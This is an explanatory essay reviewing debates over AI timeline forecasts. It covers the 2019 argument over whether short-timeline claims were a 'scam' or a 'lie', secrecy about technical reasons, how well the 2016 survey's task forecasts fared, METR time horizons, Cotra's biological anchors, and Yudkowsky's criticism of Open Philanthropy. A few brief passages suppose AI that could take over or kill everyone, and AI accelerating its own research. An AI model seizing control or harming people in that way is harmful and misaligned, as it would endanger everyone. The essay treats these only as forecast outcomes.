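Taylor accepted that deep learning was a major advance and that narrow AI might change the world substantially within 20 years. She wasn't certain that AGI would take longer than that, and she thought it possible, though unlikely, that some researchers had private information showing it would come sooner. She blamed motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what is convenient without noticing, and didn't think most of the people involved were consciously lying.

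Even so, the essay says that people are "being duped into believing a lie", and calls the lie a major one because 73 percent of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether this language was too strong for such a qualified claim.

### Pressure towards late dates

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made the most influential objections. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But he said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that hardly anyone on LessWrong had taken their dates from industry. He argued that if executives believed something for bad reasons, that was no evidence against other people's reasons for believing it.

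One reader replied that nonprofits and academics have even stronger incentives than companies to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because they sell advice, and the public needs a think tank more when it faces a great opportunity and a great risk. This answers Alexander's point about where the forecasters worked, but it gives them more reason to exaggerate the danger of AI than how soon it will arrive.

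Alexander mainly complained that Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. He compared her essay to one that calls the Democratic Party a scam because many of its voters have Democratic families or saw its advertisements, without asking whether the same is true of Republicans. He thought she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. If so, the essay should not change readers' minds, because such examples would exist whichever way the overall bias ran.

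Taylor said she could not have written that essay without lying. She compared her own essay to one side's case in court, which a judge doesn't dismiss just because somebody could argue the opposite. She also accepted that people are under pressure to agree with mainstream opinion, which in AI included medium and long timelines, and said that forecasters could account for this along with the other distortions. But the word "scam" expresses a verdict, which a court reaches only after hearing both sides.

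Other commenters supplied much of the missing case. One wrote that most AI researchers held long timelines and associated short ones with hype, and that those who had lived through an AI winter were especially afraid of losing credibility and funding when the next bubble burst. They linked to public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can get most of the benefits of hype by saying that AGI is remote but narrow AI will have profound effects, because this makes their work sound important without raising awkward questions about safety.

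A commenter who worked on practical uses of deep learning thought that professionals were trying to manage a hype cycle. In the commenter's view, the public had gone from thinking AI was wonderful around 2015 to wanting to ban or nationalise it by 2019. The commenter said that people doing useful, limited work expected to lose funding when the hype collapsed, so they had good reason to keep expectations down.

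The direction of the pressure probably depends on the audience. A professor who told colleagues in 2015 that AGI was ten years away risked looking foolish, but someone asking AI safety donors for money might feel pressure to give short timelines. In a later LessWrong discussion, one user reported asking more than five funders connected with the community about research on enhancing human intelligence, and said they had all dismissed it because they thought timelines were short. An applicant who hears that has a reason to shorten their timelines, or at least to stop mentioning long ones.

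Besides any financial motive, a belief that the world will change completely in 15 years can be a convenient excuse for avoiding hard, slow projects. Another user complained that people often answered long-term proposals with "but timelines are short", although most of those people weren't making ten-year plans anyway.

### What an argument about incentives can show

A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has an incentive to make it. Suppose someone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years meets an expert who predicts that it will. If the expert would make that prediction 80 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false, the probability rises to about 47 percent. If funding pressure leads the expert to make it 40 percent of the time when it is false, the probability rises only to about 18 percent. If the expert would make it 80 percent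 of the time whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 10 percent.

In this example, the probability never falls below 10 percent, however much pressure the expert is under. The listener ends up with whatever the other evidence supports, which could be a short timeline or a long one. A reader who had shortened their timelines only because respected people had done so should lengthen them again after discovering that those people were biased, while a reader who had relied on hardware trends would need to change theirs much less.

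Taylor had other grounds for doubting short timelines. She thought Marcus had already covered most of the technical arguments, and she admitted that she would have written a substantially different essay, or none, if she had thought the case for AGI arriving soon had merit. In a draft document, she estimated how much experience it would take to train human-level AI. She gave a 99 percent probability that it would take more than 10,000 times as many "lifetimes" of experience as AlphaZero had played games of Go. One commenter who examined the draft put this probability at about 50 percent, and gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that training would take far fewer lifetimes than AlphaZero had played games.

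Taylor replied that acting strategically in the real world over a month is much harder to learn than playing one game of Go. This is a reasonable argument, but it is hard to see how it could justify 99 percent. It also isn't evidence about anyone's motives. People who disagreed about this figure would have disagreed about the date even if nobody had money at stake.

Someone would have to measure which way the estimates lean overall. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. A randomised survey would be more direct. Researchers could tell half the respondents that their forecasts will appear under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. If 30 percent of the anonymous group and 20 percent of the named group expect AGI within 20 years, social pressure in that field is pushing stated dates later.

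That method can't detect motivated reasoning, which was Taylor's main concern, because people who have deceived themselves will give the same answer anonymously. The best test would be to collect forecasts of nearer milestones, wait a few years and check whether people whose income depends on AI arriving soon predicted them too early more often than others did. Even then, people who already expect fast progress may be more likely to take those jobs, so it would help to compare the same people's forecasts before and after they changed employers. Neither Taylor nor any of her critics had such data.

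### Keeping the reasons private

Taylor's colleague had treated secret reasons as a sign of lying. Taylor reported that a well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, in case thinking about them helped people build AGI sooner.

Several commenters defended this kind of secrecy. One worked for MIRI and helped run LessWrong, but was writing in a personal capacity. This commenter found it plausible that technology executives' forecasts were inflated, but thought it unreasonable to conclude that people should discuss the strategy of dangerous technologies openly. Physicists in the 1930s and 1940s had good reason not to debate in public whether nuclear weapons were possible. Similarly, someone who expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together can't explain why without telling others to combine them.

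Secrecy also affects who appears to be winning the argument. One commenter imagined a person named Alice, who won't discuss biological weapons in public because terrorists might learn from what she says. If a critic writes that such weapons are very hard to use, Alice can't reply by listing the steps involved. Readers see an unanswered objection and can't tell whether she has a good answer.

Even a conclusion shared without its reasoning can reveal something. One commenter recalled that the United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, though the figures clearly didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed that the Shuttle must have a secret use and built a copy so that they would be ready. There was no such use, but if there had been, knowing that the Americans had a reason might have helped the Soviets find it.

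One commenter proposed, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their full probability distribution for AGI's arrival and say what share of it rests on technical reasons they won't disclose and what share on public reasons, such as the record of other technologies. The commenter thought this would have very little downside, since naming a type of reasoning reveals far less than the reasoning itself.

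This is a good idea, but a share alone doesn't show whether the private reasons raise or lower the forecast. If someone gives AGI a 50 percent chance within 20 years and says that 60 percent of this rests on private reasons, the public evidence might point to 20 percent or to 80. It would be clearer to publish two forecasts, one with the private reasons and one without. Suppose these are 50 and 20 percent. A reader who gives the private reasons an even chance of being sound, and would otherwise ignore them, can settle on 35 percent. If the forecaster later proves badly wrong, other people can also see whether the private reasons caused the error.

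In 2019, forecasts as short as those drawn up at the Future of Humanity Institute were still private, so publishing the numbers would have helped outsiders. It would not have satisfied people who feared that an early date would attract companies to the field. Another suggestion was to find someone both sides trusted to hear the private argument and report whether it was any good.

### The argument about the word "lie"

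The discussion soon moved from AI to honesty. In his first comment, Alexander had objected to using "scam" and "lie" for the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased like everyone else. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, was of lying, but that he had still run the scheme.

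Alexander expanded his objection into a separate essay, "Against Lie Inflation". He argued that everyone is biased to some degree, so if "lie" included biased belief, the word would apply to almost everybody and convey little information. He also thought that people accused of lying get angry and stop listening, while people told they may be biased sometimes reconsider.

A long reply on LessWrong rejected the second reason, arguing that whether an accusation makes someone angry has no bearing on whether it is true. The reply argued that a narrow definition can also be abused, because people who mislead others for their own benefit can escape blame by never quite forming the thought that they are lying. It added that motivated reasoning, unlike an innocent mistake, responds to incentives, so blaming people for it might reduce it. Alexander eventually answered that people invent words for their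 own use, and that consequences are a good reason to prefer one definition to another.

A commenter illustrated the distinction with someone who says they will arrive in ten minutes when it will take twenty. Three kinds of people might say this. The first would admit to twenty if asked privately. The second would sincerely repeat "ten" because they have avoided thinking about the traffic. The third has thought carefully and is just wrong. The commenter called only the first a liar. Taylor's essay seemed to place people with short timelines in the second group, but the commenter thought most of them belonged in the third.

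All three people are equally late, so the differences between them don't matter to someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive. They do matter for deciding how to get more accurate answers. Anonymity might get the first person to tell the truth. The second would still say "ten" anonymously, but a record of past arrival times might correct that estimate.

Definitions of lying also leave out statements that mislead without being false. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think*, another essay from this dispute, illustrates the problem with a scene from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The leaders of a government science institute are embarrassed that private industry invented a new metal alloy before they did, and they fear losing their funding. The institute issues a public warning that implies the alloy is dangerous without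 saying so. An AI organisation could similarly mislead people by publicising every surprising success and keeping quiet about stalled projects, even if all its statements were true.

### Later judgements

LessWrong users later reviewed and voted on the best posts of 2019, and they disagreed about this essay. One person nominated it as a helpful perspective but said it wasn't very rigorous and didn't support its hypothesis well. Another, who had argued strongly against parts of it at the time, thought it had led to months of work on language and honesty. A reviewer who preferred the comments to the essay recommended including it in the collection only if the comments were included too. Someone else was grateful for permission to stop treating timelines as the central question.

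In 2025, the commenter who had worried about the hype cycle returned to say "I was way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. Whatever their incentives, the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that most people underrated it. The commenter still thought that "AGI" might have been the wrong name for what was coming, and that some of the promoters argued badly.

This weakens the suspicion that the optimists were mostly exaggerating for personal gain, but their estimates may still have been biased. Someone paid to exaggerate can turn out to be right if the technology improves faster than they privately expected.

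The journalist Dylan Matthews, who had criticised effective altruism's focus on AI in 2015, also changed his mind. *The AI people have been right a lot* describes people he knew then who went on to devote most of their careers to AI. He thought this was a poor bet, but it turned out better than he could have imagined. Giving up other careers is some evidence that they were sincere, though sincere people can still reason badly. Matthews doesn't think his mistake was failing to adopt their exact views about the dangers of AI, since they disagreed with one another and some moved into safety work only later. But they all took seriously the possibility that AI would become hugely important.

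## How the estimates look in late 2026

Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, which is still more than nine years away, and many of the median dates that people gave between 2014 and 2019 are later still. In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused the organisation of having had bad timelines. One reader on the EA Forum objected that nobody could know this yet, because AGI had not arrived. The reader was right, but there is already some evidence about which forecasts were reasonable.

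### Judging a probability before its deadline

Even in 2036, a single outcome will be a weak test of a low probability. If transformative AI has arrived by then, that will be a good reason to trust someone who said 10 percent more than someone who said 1 percent, because the first person gave that outcome ten times the probability. If it hasn't, the second person will have given the outcome only 1.1 times the probability that the first did (99 percent compared with 90).

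Until then, people can score forecasts of smaller milestones whose predicted dates have passed. They can also look at what the same forecasters now say about the same event.

Karnofsky's estimate rose a lot, though the passage of time alone should have lowered it. If the yearly chance is constant, a 10 percent chance over twenty years falls to about 5 percent once ten years have passed without the event. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 percent, and thought it would pass 50 percent by about 2031. Four years earlier, he had written that he would have a hard time understanding why anyone would put the chance by 2036 above 50 percent.

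A rise that large should be rare. Forecasters who expect to raise their estimate later should raise it now, so today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold in the future. Someone whose estimate is 10 percent should therefore see at most a one in five chance of it ever reaching 50 percent, and someone whose estimate is 1 percent should see at most a one in fifty chance.

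Karnofsky gave only a lower bound in 2016, so the rise doesn't show that he was wrong. If the new estimate is sound, it counts against people who put the chance near 1 percent at the time. But it may not be sound, because it is still an opinion, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in people believing that powerful AI is close.

### Ten tasks from the 2016 survey

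The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is a better test, because Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. The table compares ten of the median answers with what happened.

| Task | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Not by then |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
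| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by then |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players using only video of the screen | 2022 | Not on those terms |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Language models, by about 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2024 | Not by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4, 2023 |
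| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Partly, by 2026 |

Eight of the ten dates have passed, and AI did four of those eight tasks on time. Respondents gave AI an even chance of doing each task by its date, so four is the number to expect if they were well calibrated. But eight tasks are too few to establish much. A group whose dates were right only 30 percent of the time would still get at least four right about one time in five.

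Scoring only the dates that have passed also leaves out the survey's largest errors. The respondents expected AI to take until 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam math competition. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. That was about 25 years earlier than forecast, but anyone who waited until 2050 to score the forecast would record only that AI had met the deadline.

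AI came to write, code and do mathematics earlier than the respondents expected, but was later than they expected at folding laundry and building Lego. They had expected robots to fold laundry almost thirty years before a program could match the best Putnam entrants. Errors in opposite directions like these don't show up in a single date for "human-level AI".

Some of the scores are debatable. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active *StarCraft II* players in 2019, but it read data from the game instead of watching the screen. Counting it as a success would make the score five out of eight.

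Sceptics were also right about some milestones. One of the researchers Yudkowsky challenged in 2017 predicted that no program would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas within two years. The prediction seems to have held, though programs reached about 90 percent later in 2019.

Around 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16 percent. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, gave it at least 5 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was the best of the three, but all of them had thought it unlikely.

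### How close AI is to being transformative

Karnofsky wrote his detailed definition of transformative AI partly so that people could later judge whether it had arrived. AI meets the definition if it satisfies any one of three conditions.

#### Doing the work of scientists

This condition requires AI that could develop a transformative technology without human scientists. The AI could still meet the condition while working with people, who Karnofsky noted might speed up the work.

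AI has come furthest in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because solving it depended on insight. The development of AI was supposed to be unpredictable for the same reason, but AI can now supply at least some of the insights needed.

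Proving a famous conjecture is only part of a scientist's work, though. Other people had chosen these problems long before, and a computer can check a proof. A scientist developing a new technology also has to decide which questions are worth asking and judge messy experimental results.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure both kinds of ability. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about one hour. They found the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the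 autumn of 2028.

The results on tasks that require judgement were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers, but a computer can't mark the choice of a research direction.

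A horizon of 27 hours also doesn't mean that an AI can do 27 hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to the work of a new hire or freelancer with little background. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this difference is enormous. Naam compares figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal work with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so at METR's rate it would delay the predicted dates by 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because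 OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied. If that continues, the 2028 date could be many years too early.

There is also direct evidence about AI research. METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with AI's contribution to research probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

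AI already does a significant part of scientists' work in mathematics and AI research, but not yet all of it. If the missing part is judgement, the time horizon may be of little use for predicting when AI will have it.

#### Doing most jobs

AI can meet this condition by covering either most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or more than half of all wages. The wage threshold looks much easier to reach, because office workers in rich countries earn a large share of the total. More than a quarter of the world's workers were in farming in 2016, and many others were driving, cleaning, building or looking after people. Such work requires robots, and the survey's respondents were too optimistic about those.

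Current models can do many office tasks cheaply. It is much more doubtful that they can do whole office jobs unaided, because most of those jobs depend on the kind of background knowledge that METR leaves out of its tasks. AI clearly does not meet this condition yet, but nobody has a good measure of how far short it falls.

#### Driving a transition directly

The remaining condition is met if surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology becomes the main driver of a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave the example of AI that greatly expands surveillance by reading huge amounts of data with little human labour. Current models can read that much data, but there is no sign yet of a transition on that scale.

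The best candidate in late 2026 may be AI that improves AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better AI. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, he updated strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computers for experiments would hold everything back from the start, but the shortage could still appear later.

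None of the three conditions clearly holds, so Karnofsky's event hasn't happened. But the record since 2016 fits his claim that a 10 percent chance was reasonable much better than it fits the view that such AI was obviously generations away.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy completed the best-known timelines report of the years that followed. It developed the old comparison between computers and brains. Instead of asking when a computer would match a brain, Cotra asked when someone could afford to *train* a transformative model. The calculation has four steps:

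1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce this over time as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much computation the largest project could afford each year.
4. For each year, find the probability that the project could afford enough.

For the first and hardest step, Cotra weighted six comparisons with biology, or "anchors". The table summarises her assumptions, as quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post.

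| Anchor | Operations needed in 2020 (median) | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, quick feedback on each attempt | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Neural network, medium wait for feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Neural network, long wait for feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
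| Everything animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Cotra's median estimate was 2050, but that date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets, because the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion.

The rate of algorithmic improvement also matters. One study Cotra used found that the computation needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Over ten years, halving every three years cuts the requirement tenfold, while halving every 16 months cuts it about 180-fold. Cotra had some reason to be cautious, because the study covered only one task and six models.

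Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, replaced the inputs he disagreed with in the same model and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if one method gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, forecasters are starting with an intuition and choosing inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's objection. People can use a model like this to find exactly where they disagree, which they could not do with the surveys, but it doesn't settle who is right.

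Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He later summarised his argument by saying that neither he nor Cotra knew when AGI would arrive and that her premises were clearly false, but that if pressed, he would say her timelines were too long. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting bounds.

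In 2022, two years after her original forecast, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in response to GPT-3 and the systems that followed it. Another person in the 2025 discussion identified a different flaw in the original report, which left out how AI would speed up research before it became transformative. Tom Davidson added this in a later report for Open Philanthropy.

Cotra's definition is also far more demanding than it sounds. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, pointed out in a reply to Yudkowsky that Cotra meant software able to make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20 to 30 percent a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. An AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and put many programmers out of work and still fall far short of this. Barnett thought that 2050 was still a reasonable median for when such software would arrive, and gave 2045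 as his own.

### Where the medians moved

AI Impacts repeated its survey of machine learning researchers in 2022 and 2023, with the same strict definition of HLMI. The median date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, only a year earlier than in 2016. It fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. The framing effect was still present in 2023, when respondents expected full automation of all occupations in 2116, 69 years after they expected machines to be able to do every task.

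| Forecast | Made in | What it is about | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Cotra | 2020 | World economy could grow ten times faster | 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | The same | 2040 |
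| Barnett | 2025 | The same | 2045 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | 2060 |
| Karnofsky | 2025 | The same | About 2031 |
| Ord | 2026 | Science advances twice as fast, and AI could take over | 2038 |

In the same 2025 discussion, Barnett and Karnofsky gave forecasts with dates 14 years apart. Part of that gap comes from their definitions, because AI could meet Karnofsky's once it was able to do half of all paid work, before its effect on growth was known. Wherever the table has repeated forecasts from the same person or survey on the same question, the date moved earlier, and differences in definition can't explain those changes.

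A coherent forecaster can't expect to be wrong in a known direction, so past underestimates alone don't justify moving every forecast earlier still. Cotra's recent record shows why people might want to do so anyway. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of falling between 15 and 40. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model had reached twelve hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

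By late November the best public figure was 27 hours, close to her original median. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime and its February estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Still, her January forecast now looks better than her March correction. For 2025 she was slightly too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

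### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky prompted many of these disclosures with a post that criticized Open Philanthropy and the Oxford group and asked insiders to refute his claims if they could. He said the two groups believed that the median date for AGI was distant and that the chance of "utter AI ruin" was 10 percent or less. In his view, they had reached both beliefs by bad reasoning, let those beliefs control funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

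Yudkowsky's main example on timelines was Cotra's report, and his main example on risk was a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based roughly on that view.

He wanted replies to show that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had decided where substantial money went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He did not think it was enough that staff could voice other opinions or that dissenters still got invited to parties.

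He also did not accept the published estimate of a 10 percent chance by 2036 as a defence. He compared it to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who, while another passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, stands up and announces that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10 percent chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

#### Whether long timelines controlled the money

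One LessWrong commenter, who knew the organisation's staff, replied that they had often acted on shorter timelines than the ones Yudkowsky described. Many thought a world with early AI was easier to influence, so they aimed their work at it, much as Cotton-Barratt had recommended in 2015. The commenter had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to work on such scenarios. Karnofsky's 2016 post supports this. He wrote that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was an important reason he ranked AI so highly.

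In his own reply, Karnofsky distinguished good predictions from good decisions. A trader can decide well whether to buy a share without a full probability distribution for its price. Between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. A 10 to 50 percent chance by 2036 seemed to him more than enough to justify urgency. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and more spending.

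The commenter who had worked at CHAI conceded more, saying that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy in 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10 percent chance of ruin would be fair. But the commenter said these figures had made little difference to grants for technical research, because almost everyone wanted to act on the more urgent scenarios anyway.

These replies are a good answer to the claim that a 2050 median determined the funding. A funder using a probability threshold would behave just as they describe. The replies come mostly from people defending their own record or their colleagues', but the 2016 post is a public document from the time.

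#### Whether they drowned out urgency

The replies are less convincing about the effects of publicity. A reader who learned that the field's largest funder had published a long report with a median of 2050 could easily conclude that there was plenty of time, whatever its staff privately planned for. Yudkowsky added that researchers learn what a funder believes and write papers to suit it. He also claimed that all the prizes in Open Philanthropy's contest for essays challenging its views on AI went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. That contest was in 2023, after ChatGPT, so it falls outside his own test.

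Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as earnest attempts to put reasoning in public where others could dispute it. He thought this was a step forward, though he disagreed with parts of them. Yudkowsky replied that they were earnest, but that there are "higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error". Cotton-Barratt's defence is reasonable for a research group but less complete for a funder, whose published opinions carry weight with everyone who hopes for a grant.

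Ord's record of the 2017 exercise showed that Yudkowsky was mistaken about the Oxford group, at least on timelines. MacAskill said he had been wrong about timelines, but that people shouldn't treat his views as Oxford's.

#### Forecasts that were too early

Several people objected that forecasts of AI arriving too soon had received too little criticism. MacAskill thought the safety researchers who argued in 2017 for a five-year timeline had been remarkably insightful about scaling but "obviously quantitatively too aggressive". Their five years ended in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released. Anthropic forecast a "country of geniuses" in a data centre by early 2027, which is only months away.

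Another commenter tried to score Yudkowsky by inferring his median date for AI killing everyone. The commenter put it at 2028 to 2030, based on Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan and a half-joking tweet about whether children conceived in December 2022 would live to see kindergarten. By this estimate, Yudkowsky will have beaten Cotra if an AI capable of killing everyone arrives before 2037, which the commenter thought 55 percent likely. Yudkowsky protested that he had mostly said he didn't know the date, which is fair, but it also means nobody can score him on it.

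### Which methods have done best

The list of open problems has aged better than one would expect of something so informal. A LessWrong commenter called section 2.2 of Karnofsky's 2016 post, which describes the list, "pretty prescient". Karnofsky had thought deep learning might need only a few more breakthroughs. Ten years later, the leading systems for writing, programming and mathematics are all deep learning systems built in much the same way.

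Karnofsky's main warning was that difficulty with unsupervised learning might slow the whole field down. Language models now get most of their knowledge through unsupervised learning, by predicting the next word in vast amounts of unlabelled text. He and his advisers were right not to assume that the problem would take decades.

Forecasts based on computing power were right about what would drive AI progress but less reliable about when it would happen. Cotra's report forecast training runs costing a billion dollars by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. People who believed in scaling anticipated what companies would do much better than skilled general forecasters did, but the same belief led to the failed five-year forecasts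 of 2017.

Survey forecasts were reasonably accurate for tasks a few years off and poor for distant ones, where the wording of the question had also affected answers most. We can learn almost nothing yet about the surveys' accuracy from their early dates for human-level AI. The most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024. It didn't arrive by then, but they had given that outcome a 90 percent chance.

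The ranking is tentative because most of the successes have the same cause. AI succeeded earlier than estimated at Python, essays, the Putnam competition and research mathematics because one kind of system, the large language model, turned out to be good at all of them. Suppose such a system had a 60 percent chance of appearing by 2026 if a few general methods are enough, and a 10 percent chance if AI needs many specialised insights. The evidence then favours the first view by six to one. Counting those four successes and translation separately would make it 7,776 to one, which is absurd.

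Someone who favoured the many-insights view by three to one in 2016 should now favour the general view by two to one. That is a large change, but it leaves a one in three chance that the remaining problems, such as research judgement or getting a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker, will need ideas nobody has had yet.
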